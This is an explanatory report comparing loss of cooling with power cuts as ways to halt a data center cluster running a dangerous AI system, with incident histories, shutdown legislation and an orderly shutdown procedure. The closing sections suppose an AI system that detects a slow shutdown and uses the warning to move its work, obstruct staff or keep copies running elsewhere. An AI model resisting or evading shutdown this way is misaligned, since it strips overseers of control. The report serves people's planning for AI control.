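Extreme heat can be forecast days ahead, and the outdoor temperature normally takes hours to peak, so an operator usually has time to slow a training job or move work to a cooler site before the coolant gets too warm.

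### How long a cooling tower can run on stored water

NVIDIA describes a dry-cooled closed loop that the operator fills once and keeps sealed for the life of the building. An interruption to the water supply would therefore matter only if the loop leaked or needed refilling after maintenance. A cooling tower needs a constant supply of make-up water because it rejects heat mainly by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 MJ, nearly 60 times as much as warming it by 10 K.

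100 MW ÷ 2.4 MJ/kg = 42 kg a second, or 150 cubic meters an hour

A tower releases some heat by warming the air, so it can evaporate less water than this, especially in cold weather. But it also has to drain some water to keep minerals from building up. If it drained one liter for every three it evaporated, the site would need 200 cubic meters an hour. A tower that serves chillers also has to release the heat from their compressors.

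Published averages are consistent with these amounts. NVIDIA's figure for conventional towers, 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year, is about 110 cubic meters an hour for 100 MW. Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026), in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, give a typical range equivalent to 100 to 300 cubic meters an hour for the same load. The air-cooled version of the Tampa hall would use about 345 cubic meters an hour at this scale, including the water it drains.

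If the supply stops, the site can draw on the water in the tower basins and any storage tanks. Operators rarely publish how much they store, so the volumes below are only illustrative:

| Usable water on site | Time at 150 m³ an hour | Time at 300 m³ an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m³ | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,800 m³ | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 10,800 m³ | 3 days | 1.5 days |

If the same 1,800 cubic meters were stored as chilled water that could warm by 10 K, it would last less than 13 minutes. Water absorbs far more heat by evaporating than by warming 10 K, so a site can run much longer without its water supply than without its chillers.

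Staff could make the water last even longer by reducing the computing load or trucking in more water. Halving the load would roughly double the time. Keeping up with evaporation at full load would take five 30-cubic-meter tankers an hour, which would be hard to sustain, but fewer deliveries could still replace part of the supply.

Once the basins are empty, the tower can no longer cool the chillers' condensers. The chillers trip, and the facility water warms as it would after any other chiller failure. The site would probably have hours of warning and then about 10 to 25 minutes before its liquid-cooled GPUs overheated, but an operator would more likely shut the machines down in an orderly way before then.

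A restriction on water use has a milder effect than a complete cutoff. A site that normally evaporates 150 cubic meters of water an hour but is limited to 100 could run at about two-thirds of its load, or at full load if other cooling made up the difference.

### Which designs companies are building

Suppliers' latest reference designs for large AI sites rely on dry coolers but also include chillers. NVIDIA's includes an example for about 250 MW, with 1,536 racks and 110,592 GPUs. Its dry coolers use no evaporative water, and its central plant has chillers and supplies warmer water to the CDUs than to the air handlers. Trane's design is for a 1 GW site. These designs are recommendations from companies that sell equipment for such sites, and they don't show what operators have built.

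Among existing sites, however, evaporative cooling is especially common in newer, larger facilities, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). It puts direct water use by US data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and cites projections of 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Such growth would be hard to explain if nearly all new sites used closed loops and dry coolers. But the foundation's count covers all kinds of data centers, and sites designed for Rubin systems have had little time to affect it.

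Older equipment will also remain in use for years. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2023), 67% of respondents used chilled water to cool the air in their halls. The effect of losing chillers or water will therefore vary widely among AI sites, depending partly on each building's design date and which GPUs it holds.

### Exposure to heat and water shortages in 2026

Rosa and Sangiorgio mapped 9,347 data centers worldwide and found that 25% were in regions with at least one month of water scarcity a year. About 15% faced five months or more, and 6% faced nine months or more. They expect the 25% share could reach a third as soon as the 2040s. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of US data center construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress.

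These figures count locations without accounting for the cooling system at each one. A closed-loop site in a dry region may need very little water on site, while a site with evaporative towers in a wet region can still lose its supply if a water main breaks. Public water systems provide 97% of the water that US data centers use, according to the Water Foundation, so many sites share their supply with nearby homes and businesses.

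Cooling towers also evaporate more water in a heatwave, when the public supply may be short, so a tank that lasts 12 hours at the average rate would run out sooner. *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand* (Alexander, 2026) reports that England's Environment Agency found a clear summer peak in meter readings from about 200 data centers.

First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) estimates that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in markets with at least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C) or droughts of at least 15 weeks. The share is 89% in the Asia-Pacific region, 50% in the Americas, and 46% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

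The heat threshold is less worrying for the newest GPU sites than for older ones. When the outdoor air is 32°C, a dry cooler supplying 45°C coolant still has 13 K of margin, so a site could have 50 such days a year without needing chillers. Drought might not affect its cooling at all.

First Street's rankings are also a poor guide to whether a particular hall will fail. London has the second-lowest climate risk on its list, yet the same report cites the London failures of July 2022 as its example of heat exceeding design limits. Cooling plant built for a mild climate can have less margin in a rare heatwave than plant built for a hot climate.

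Frank (2026), in *Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says*, warns of periodic shutdowns from power outages or water restrictions, but First Street expects heat and drought mainly to reduce usable capacity gradually and raise costs. Sudden shutdowns are more likely when several systems are strained at once. In the same week, a heatwave could weaken the grid, increase a cooling tower's need for water and reduce the public water supply, and each backup might then depend on another resource that was also short.

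The table lists the failures in this section and the two faster ones from the previous section. The times in seconds and minutes are mostly calculations for equipment at full load, because measurements from current GPU sites are not public.

| Failure | Typical time to effect | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant stops flowing through the cold plates | Seconds | Spare pumps, backup power, chip power |
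| CDU stops passing heat to the facility water | About 2 to 3 minutes | Volume and starting temperature of the coolant |
| Chillers stop when the site needs them, but water keeps circulating | About 10 to 25 minutes for liquid-cooled GPUs, often less for air-cooled equipment | Water volume, chilled-water storage, restart time |
| Chillers stop at a warm-water site in mild weather | No effect on liquid-cooled GPUs | Outdoor temperature, other equipment that needs cold air |
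| All dry cooler fans stop, but water keeps circulating | About 6 to 17 minutes | Water volume, coolant temperature, backup power for fans |
| Outdoor air passes a dry cooler's design temperature | Hours, with a gradual loss of capacity | Cooler size, computing load, chillers for hot days |
| Make-up water stops at a site with cooling towers | Hours to days | Stored water, computing load, weather, deliveries |
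| Make-up water stops at a site with closed loops and dry coolers | Usually no effect | Leaks, maintenance |

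## Cooling and power compared as ways to stop a cluster

On 20 October 2026, a data center in Google's London cloud region lost its grid supply, and its machines stopped seven minutes later. In July 2022, staff at another building in the same region switched off its servers about three and a half hours after the first cooling alert. The power loss stopped machines much sooner, but that speed depended on an unusual combination of faults. At many sites, cutting the grid supply would not stop the machines at all.

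### The London power failure of October 2026

An underground cable outside the site failed at 06:53, according to Google Cloud (2026). The building normally has two main grid feeds, but staff had disconnected one for repairs, so the fault on the other cut off the whole supply. The diesel generators should then have started, but their controllers checked for voltage on the grid side of both feeds and sent no start signal because the disconnected feed was still live there.

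Batteries with about five minutes of charge carried the load. Staff tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, but the same voltage reading blocked the command. By 07:00 the batteries had run out, and servers, storage and network equipment lost power. Staff had to connect a standby grid supply, which began delivering power at 07:54 and reached the data halls by 08:20.

Seven minutes is about a thirtieth of the time that passed in July 2022, but the comparison is rough. The incidents happened in different buildings, and Google has not published the load in either. In 2022 the cooling weakened during a heatwave, whereas in 2026 the power failed outright. Staff in 2022 also spent those hours trying to avoid a shutdown, while in 2026 no one chose when the batteries ran out.

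Turning off the power also stopped the machines in 2022. According to Google Cloud's timeline, the building's virtual machines stopped two minutes after the decision to switch off the servers, although the shutdown may have begun earlier. But in the Netherlands in July 2026, staff needed about 55 minutes to switch off all the equipment they could reach.

### Three ways to cut the power

An operator can disconnect the racks from inside the building. A utility can cut off grid power while the site's generators still work. The site can also lose every source of electricity, as the London building did.

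Disconnecting the racks from power is the most direct way to stop a cluster. Batteries and generators usually feed the racks through breakers, so opening those breakers cuts off the backup supplies too. A server's own power supply stores only enough energy to run it for a fraction of a second.

Some racks have their own batteries, which a shutdown must also disconnect. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* describes an open rack standard in which each battery unit supplies 15 kW for four minutes. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* warns that a computer with an internal battery keeps running after someone uses the room's emergency switch, unless an installer has connected that switch to the computer's own emergency power-off circuit.

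Many American computer rooms have such a switch because of fire rules. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018), the US National Electrical Code allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms if the operator provides an approved way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone.

Under the code, systems that must run continuously for reasons such as national security or business continuity don't need remote switches if, among other conditions, their operators have an approved shutdown procedure and qualified staff always available. A large AI cluster might qualify, so it may have a shutdown procedure instead of a single switch.

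Cutting grid power is the easiest of the three for an outside authority to order, but it usually leaves the computers running. On 22 July 2026, a power line in Northern Virginia failed, and about 3,800 MW of data center load left the grid without warning. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that the data centers had switched to backup generation. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives the same explanation for an earlier loss of data center load in its *Incident Review*.

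Once the generators are running, the site can continue until it runs out of fuel. The Uptime Institute's minimum is 12 hours of stored fuel, according to Mission Critical, and deliveries can keep the generators running longer.

A growing number of sites don't depend on the grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage site in Virginia that gets all its electricity from its own eight gas turbines. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 2 GW of on-site gas generation running at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned. Developers may never build much of the planned capacity, but disconnecting the grid would not stop a cluster at any site that can run entirely on its own turbines.

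The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* provides for reducing the demand of large power users, but its purpose is to protect the grid. It covers new or expanded connections above a threshold normally set at 75 MW. In an energy emergency, the grid operator can have utilities order customers whose backup generators can supply at least half of their site's demand to either run those generators or reduce their load. A data center that switched to its generators would comply without shutting down any computers.

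The Texas law goes further for most large users connected after 2025. Utilities must have a way to curtail these users during a firm load shed, when the grid operator orders cuts to keep the grid from collapsing. Utility Dive describes these cuts as mandatory. The cuts still limit only what a site draws from the grid, and the law does not forbid the site from running on its own generators.

A grid cut could briefly stop a liquid-cooled cluster whose coolant pumps have no UPS, but the operator could restart it soon after the generators restored power to the pumps.

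A site loses all power only when both the grid and its backups fail. This happened in London in 2026 and at Google's zone in Columbus, Ohio, in March 2025, where the UPS failed after the grid supply did. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* reports more than six hours of disruption there. These cases show that a total loss of power stops machines within minutes, or sooner if the UPS fails too. But an operator who wanted to stop the machines would have no reason to drain the batteries, because staff could disconnect the racks immediately.

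### The case for cooling

Removing the cooling would get around the batteries, generators and turbines that keep a data center running through a grid cut, because none of them can take heat out of a building. It would work just as well at a site with its own power plant, because the electricity generated there also turns into heat.

Cooling also takes much more space to store than fuel. To last 12 hours on stored chilled water, a 100 MW site would need more than 100,000 cubic meters, or about 40 Olympic swimming pools. Generators that get 4 kWh of electricity from each liter of diesel could supply 100 MW for the same time with about 300 cubic meters of fuel.

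The argument is stronger for dense GPU racks, which might shut down much sooner after a complete loss of coolant flow than after a total loss of outside power. By the earlier estimate, a GPU at full load could shut down about nine seconds after its coolant stopped flowing, while the London batteries kept servers running for seven minutes. The difference could grow as chips become more powerful.

Another possible advantage of thermal shutdown in an emergency is that the protection is in the hardware, so it can work even if staff have lost control of the software or the network. That would matter if they could no longer trust the cluster to obey a shutdown command.

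But disconnecting the racks from power does the same things faster. It also works on a site with its own power plant, and it doesn't rely on the cluster's software if staff operate the breakers by hand. The US electrical code calls for a way to disconnect the room's dedicated cooling alongside the disconnect for its computers. Someone with lawful access to both would have little reason to turn off the cooling and wait for the computers to overheat.

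Cutting off cooling is even less practical for an authority outside the site. Electricity usually arrives through a utility's equipment, which the authority could disconnect, though with limited effect. Most data centers produce their own cooling. Some depend on a public water supply, but stored water can last for hours or days, and a site with dry coolers may need none. To remove the rest of the cooling, the authority would need the operator's cooperation or access to the site, and with either it could disconnect the racks instead.

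### Spare equipment and partial cooling

Cooling systems also have backups. The Uptime Institute grades data centers from Tier I to Tier IV by how well they withstand faults and maintenance. Flexential, a data center operator, lists spare chillers, heat rejection equipment and pumps among the features of Tier II. If a site needs five chillers at full load and has six, it can lose one and still have enough cooling. Losing two leaves it with 80% of what it needs.

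A table from Siemens shows that only Tier IV requires continuous cooling, so a site in a lower tier may briefly lose cooling while power switches over. Even a brief interruption can stop a liquid-cooled rack, but the stop would be short, and the cluster could resume once cooling restarted.

A lasting partial loss of cooling is more likely to slow a cluster than to stop it. If the 1 MW example hall keeps only 30% of its cooling, at full load it produces 700 kW more heat than it can remove. With a heat capacity of 45 MJ/K, it warms by about 0.9 K a minute, or 10 K in 11 minutes. If the operator cuts the load to 300 kW, the remaining cooling can remove all the heat produced, so the temperature stops rising and the hall can run at 30% load indefinitely.

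The match isn't exact. Fans and power equipment in the hall also produce heat, so the computers can't use the full 30%. But a dry cooler releases more heat when its water is warmer, so a site that can tolerate hotter coolant may be able to run more than 30%. The remaining cooling also has to reach the racks that are still on. If it serves a different hall, the operator has to move the work there.

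Thirty percent of a large cluster is still a powerful computer. At a site with 100 MW of GPU racks, 30% would support about 230 racks at 130 kW each, or more than 16,000 GPUs. A 30-day training job would take 100 days if it ran as efficiently on the smaller number of GPUs. An AI system that answers requests could handle about 30% as many, which might be enough if most of its work could wait.

This adjustment can happen without planning. Overheating GPUs throttle, and machines that shut down stop adding heat, so the remaining cooling may be enough for the rest. In Sydney in 2023, a partial shutdown allowed the failed chillers to restart.

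To halt a cluster with heat, an operator would have to remove nearly all its cooling and keep it off, because a partly cooled cluster can still run part of its load. A partial power cut has a similar limit, since a site with 30% of its power can run about 30% of its load. But staff can choose which 70% of the racks to disconnect, and those racks stop completely. With partial cooling, the hottest or least tolerant equipment fails first, which may not be the equipment the operator wanted to stop.

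### Which machines stop, and who else uses them

How precisely cooling can stop a cluster depends on which part of the cooling system is lost. A coolant loop serves the fewest machines, from a single rack to a row or more. In Vertiv's example, three CDUs serve 4 MW of equipment, which would be about 28 GB300 racks, or roughly 2,000 GPUs.

The racks on one loop may all belong to the same customer, especially if that customer has rented the whole cluster. Stopping the loop would then do little direct harm to others. It would also leave air-cooled storage and network equipment running, which could help an investigator examine the stored data.

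Losing air cooling puts every rack that shares the hall's air at risk, whether it holds GPUs, disks or another customer's servers. A hall in a colocation building, where companies rent space for their own machines, can contain equipment from many companies. In a cloud provider's hall, customers may share individual servers.

The outdoor cooling plant usually serves more than one hall. In Sydney, the five chillers that failed to restart served two halls. NVIDIA's 250 MW reference design has a central plant for 110,592 GPUs. If an operator stopped such a plant to halt a job on 2,000 of those GPUs, the other 98% would overheat as well.

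A cooling fault in one tenant's space can also affect other tenants in the building. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2023) describes a cooling pipe leak in a part of a Paris data center that Google did not use. The water reached a UPS room and led to a fire. Everyone had to leave the building, and the response included a power shutdown.

Staff can cut power more selectively than cooling. They can switch off one server or rack, open a breaker for a row, or disconnect a whole hall. Farther upstream, a power cut affects many racks at once, as a cooling cut does. The UPS that failed at Brookhaven in 2025 served up to 80 racks, and the grid feed in London served an entire building.

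Much of the harm in London fell on people with no connection to the building. Ingham (2026), in *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD*, reports that the outage disrupted Revolut's card payments and affected customers of Lloyds, the delivery company DPD and the property website Rightmove. Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026) also covers the effect on banks.

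Customers in Google's other two London zones, which kept their power, also had problems. Work from the failed zone moved to the others so quickly that it used up their spare capacity. One service, Apigee, keeps three copies of its data so that it can keep running if any one zone fails. Google had mistakenly put two of the three in the failed zone, and the service returned errors for more than seven hours.

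Both methods are also less effective at stopping a particular program when its work can move to another zone. Google Cloud reports that one data-processing service sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute of the failure. An AI system with copies elsewhere could continue in much the same way. A training job that needed all of a building's GPUs would be harder to move, because few other sites would have enough free GPUs.

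Suddenly cutting power to a very large cluster can also disturb the electricity grid that serves everyone nearby. When the Virginia data centers disconnected in July 2026, voltage and frequency rose, and the grid operator had to reduce generation quickly. It brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. The lost load was more than four times the estimated power for computing at OpenAI's Abilene campus in November 2026, so a grid can probably handle the sudden loss of one cluster. An authority with a few minutes to spare could still reduce the risk by warning the grid operator or switching the racks off in stages.

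### Damage, lost data and restarting

The table compares a complete loss of cooling with disconnecting the racks and with losing every power source. It leaves out cases where grid power is cut but the generators work, because the machines would normally keep running.

| | Loss of all cooling | Disconnecting racks from inside | Loss of every power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds by calculation if coolant stops flowing; about 10 to 25 minutes if chillers stop; over an hour in the Netherlands hall | Almost immediate once breakers open; perhaps 2 minutes after the decision in London in 2022 | 7 minutes in London in 2026 |
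| Certainty | High only if nearly all cooling stops; spare equipment or a lower load can keep machines running | High, if racks have no other batteries | High once batteries are empty, but the grid and all backups must fail |
| Precision | One rack or row on a coolant loop, a hall, or several halls on one plant | From one server to a whole hall | A whole building in London in 2026 |
| Damage | Failed storage in Sydney; 145 damaged servers at St Thomas' | Probably little | None reported in London in 2026 |
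| Data loss | Unsaved work, and possibly stored data | Unsaved work, unless staff save it first | Unsaved work; storage needed hours of recovery in London |
| Restart | About 10 to 14 hours after cooling returned in Sydney, the Netherlands and London in 2022 | No public timing for a case without overheating | Nearly 5 hours after power returned to the London halls in 2026 |

Losing cooling is more dangerous for hardware than losing power, which immediately stops the machines from producing heat. Without cooling, the machines keep running and get hotter. Disks and other parts may fail before the processors reach their shutdown limits, as they did at St Thomas', though heat may not have been the only cause there.

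Losing power suddenly is bad for data in a different way, because it erases a server's working memory and can interrupt disks partway through writing a file. In London in 2026, storage devices had to check and repair their contents after the power came back. Engineers delayed restoring some services because starting them too early could have made the problem worse. Google Cloud attributes part of the long recovery to steps its staff took to prevent data loss.

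A thermal shutdown erases working memory just as a power cut does, so a training job would lose its progress since the last checkpoint either way. A job that saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes would lose 15 minutes of work on average. An authority investigating an AI system might lose something more important, such as a record of what the system was doing just before it stopped. If there is time, an orderly shutdown can save that information before staff disconnect the power.

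The London building recovered faster from its 2026 power failure than a different building did from overheating in 2022. In 2026, more than 99% of virtual machines were healthy 4 hours and 48 minutes after power returned to the halls. In 2022, restoring services took 14 hours and 15 minutes after the cooling repair. Google promised after the 2022 outage to shorten its recoveries, so better procedures may explain part of the difference.

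A quick recovery could be a problem for someone trying to keep an AI system off. Google's software began assigning jobs to the London machines again at 08:40, just 20 minutes after the halls regained power. Cutting the cooling is no more certain to keep a cluster off, since an operator can restart it once the hall is cool enough. To make a halt last, staff would have to keep the racks disconnected, for instance by locking their breakers open, as electricians do during repairs.

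## Cooling in proposals for emergency AI shutdown

No prominent proposal for halting a dangerous AI system appears to name loss of cooling as the method. Most give someone the power to order a shutdown and leave the method to the company that runs the machines. Those that mention physical infrastructure usually cover electricity, whole buildings or the location of advanced chips.

### What the proposals would shut down

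Proposals modeled on nonproliferation treaties mostly apply before an emergency. They would have governments track advanced chips, stop smuggling, and protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Such a treaty could give inspectors a list of large clusters, but staff at each site would still need a way to stop the machines.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was attribution, which means working out who or what was behind the attack. Officials have to identify the right cluster before they can halt it.

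A month later, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three extreme measures against a rogue AI that had spread around the world or was about to: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system. He chose these because the United States, acting alone, might be able to use them at short notice and with global effect.

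He found serious limits in all three. At full strength, a pulse could destroy small electronic components, but a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field inside tenfold. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, which other nuclear powers might mistake for an attack. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably leave some connections working. The hunting tools are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

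Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. His pessimism is therefore not evidence against shutting down a single cluster, but it suggests that a local shutdown has to happen early, while the system still depends on that cluster.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the bill would ban the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. Clusters already running could apparently continue to run.

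The most detailed shutdown power is in an amendment by the British MP Alex Sobel, which the UK Parliament published as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would allow regulations that let a government minister order the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems running there. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

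Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. Refusing to meet these requirements would be an offense. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offense or was about to, officials could close the premises, turn systems off or take "any other action necessary to control the risk". This phrase might cover cooling, although the amendment never mentions it.

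The amendment counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or providers of essential services, have access to it. The power therefore seems not to cover an emergency caused by an unreleased model still in training, even though the operators' duties extend to data centers used for training.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical capacity to do so. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no current law guarantees they have that capacity.

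Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar shutdown powers in Britain's House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). In October the government proposed its own clause, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

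The British bill that all these amendments concern does mention cooling, but its aim is to keep the cooling running. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill's definition of a data center service includes supporting infrastructure such as power supply and cooling. The bill would require many operators to make their services more secure and resilient.

### Electricity as a safety lever

Some writers on AI safety argue that energy regulation could help control dangerous systems. A cluster that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide or move, and it usually needs a utility's permission to connect to the grid. Before approving a connection, regulators could ask what the site will run, who will use it and whether its shutdown procedures work. They could also keep the authority to cut off the site's electricity in an emergency.

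A special electricity rate for cryptocurrency computing, offered by the utility Hydro-Québec, is a partial precedent. It lets the utility reduce a customer's demand to 5% of the recent peak with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The rate is meant to manage the grid, but it shows that a large computing customer can accept deep cuts as a condition of service.

Advocates see energy rules as one layer of protection among several. The rules would do little about AI that runs on small or scattered computers, and energy regulators have no expertise in judging models. Governments could also abuse a power to demand information about customers or cut off their electricity. Advocates count cooling among the physical things a cluster depends on, but almost all the controls they propose are electrical.

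Actual emergency rules for data centers are meant to prevent blackouts, not to shut down AI. On 18 May 2026, a three-day order described in the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) authorized the grid operator PJM to deploy backup generation at data centers and other large facilities. PJM could call on utilities to carry out the deployment, which would leave the computers running.

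In August, PJM proposed a longer-term rule in its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). New data centers and other large users that did not bring enough new electricity supply would have to cut their grid use before other customers lost power. These cuts would begin at the first of three emergency alert levels, whereas PJM generally orders utilities to disconnect customers only at the third. Sites with backup generators could switch to them.

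A rule like this might make cutting grid power less useful for stopping AI, because it would give data centers another reason to install generators. But PJM also wanted a register of all users with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, which would have given officials their location, backup generation and fuel type. An authority planning to cut a site's grid supply would need to know how long the site could run without it.

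The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the proposed cuts intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) describes the issue as now largely up to the states. PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals in November. PJM proposed studying requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

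If it is unclear who can order a data center off the grid to prevent a blackout, the authority to disconnect one because of what its computers are doing will probably be at least as contested.

### Who could order the cooling off

An operator doesn't need a special law to switch off its own cooling, though it must still follow safety rules and its contracts with customers. But several companies may share responsibility for a cluster, as Oracle and OpenAI do in Abilene.

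An order to stop an AI model would therefore go to its developer, as under the American bill. An order to stop the servers would go to whoever runs them, and an order to stop the cooling would go to whoever runs the building. The building's engineers would carry out the cooling order, which might damage another company's equipment.

Governments seem to have no clear power to order cooling shut off. Some local building codes let officials disconnect a building's utilities to remove an immediate danger to life or property, but those codes suit a fire or a gas leak better than a dangerous program. A broad emergency law like Sobel's might allow officials to turn off cooling, but only after the operator had failed to comply or seemed about to fail. At that point, officials could also turn off the machines directly.

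An order to switch the machines off specifies the result and lets people who know the site choose the method. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because the site's electricity use drops sharply. An order to stop the cooling specifies only a method, so an operator could obey it and still run part of the cluster on whatever cooling remained. An operator that lost expensive GPUs this way would also have a stronger claim for compensation. Sobel's amendment would let operators apply to the High Court, which could vary the requirements or award compensation.

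### How an operator would switch a cluster off

In an orderly shutdown, cooling is the last thing to go off:

1. Cut the cluster's outside network connections if the AI system might copy itself or keep acting elsewhere.
2. Stop new jobs from starting. Save the running jobs and the system's records if there is time, then stop the jobs.
3. Shut down the servers and storage, and disconnect the racks from every power source, including any batteries inside them.
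4. Keep coolant and air moving until staff have confirmed that every rack is off and cool.
5. Keep the racks disconnected until someone with authority allows a restart.

The fourth step can be short, because a GPU stops producing heat as soon as it loses power. For the 1,000 W chip in the earlier example, multiplying the thermal resistance by the heat capacity gives the time it takes to lose about 63% of its extra heat:

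0.022 K/W × 200 J/K = 4.4 seconds

After about 13 seconds, the chip would be within roughly 1 K of the coolant temperature. If the coolant stopped first and the power stayed on, the chip would overheat and shut down in less time than that.

If power and coolant stopped at the same time, the chips should still be safe, because no new heat would enter them. The main reason to keep coolant moving is to protect racks that staff have missed or that are slow to shut down. Other parts also cool more slowly than the chips, so a few minutes of circulation would be a sensible precaution.

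Cutting the cooling first reverses this sequence. It removes the protection while the machines are still producing heat and before anyone has saved their data, so it is a poor first choice. As a last resort, it would help only if someone could lawfully turn off the cooling but had no way to turn off the racks, and such cases are probably rare. Thermal shutdown is still a useful backstop if cooling fails by accident and staff can't reach the machines.

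### Objections to a shutdown

Any shutdown can harm people unconnected to the dangerous system. The hospital disruption in London shows that losing a data center can be serious even when staff have a backup site. Sobel's amendment partly addresses this by requiring a catastrophic risk, but an official in an emergency would also need to know which services share the building. Advocates of energy rules suggest that operators classify their work in advance by whether it can be interrupted. That would help more with a power shutdown, which can be selective, than with a cooling shutdown.

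Heat may ruin a cluster's storage, and with it the evidence of what the AI system did, while the GPUs survive. Under Sobel's amendment, an operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening, and damaged disks would make both harder. Some people might accept ruined GPUs to stop a catastrophe, and might even prefer them if they wanted to prevent a restart, but locked breakers can prevent a restart without damaging the disks.

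Shutdown is harder if the operator refuses to cooperate, because officials would need access to the site whether they meant to disconnect the racks or stop the cooling. A government that expected resistance would have to arrange access, find qualified engineers and practice the shutdown beforehand. The exercises in Sobel's amendment would test an operator's ability to carry out an order, but not its willingness.

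An AI system that had taken control of the site would still depend on people to maintain the cooling plant and sometimes, as in Sydney, to restart chillers by hand. Vermeer's most extreme scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers. Until that is possible, a cluster that people refuse to maintain should eventually stop, but this could take weeks or much longer, which is too slow for an emergency shutdown.

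A slow rise in temperature also gives an AI system time to react. Software can read GPU temperatures, so a capable system might notice the warming and use the remaining minutes or hours to move its work or obstruct the staff. Disconnecting the racks gives it almost no warning, but an orderly shutdown gives it some, because saving jobs takes time and software on the cluster can detect the process. If the system has already tried to resist, staff may have to disconnect the racks at once and lose unsaved records.

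None of these methods stops a copy that is running somewhere else. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the British government rejected a kill switch mainly on the grounds that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available abroad. This objection is strong for a widely released model but weaker for one that exists on a single cluster, such as a model still in training, because a local shutdown could stop the only copy. It is also weaker if an attack depends on the computing power of one site, because copies elsewhere might be too slow or too few to continue it.
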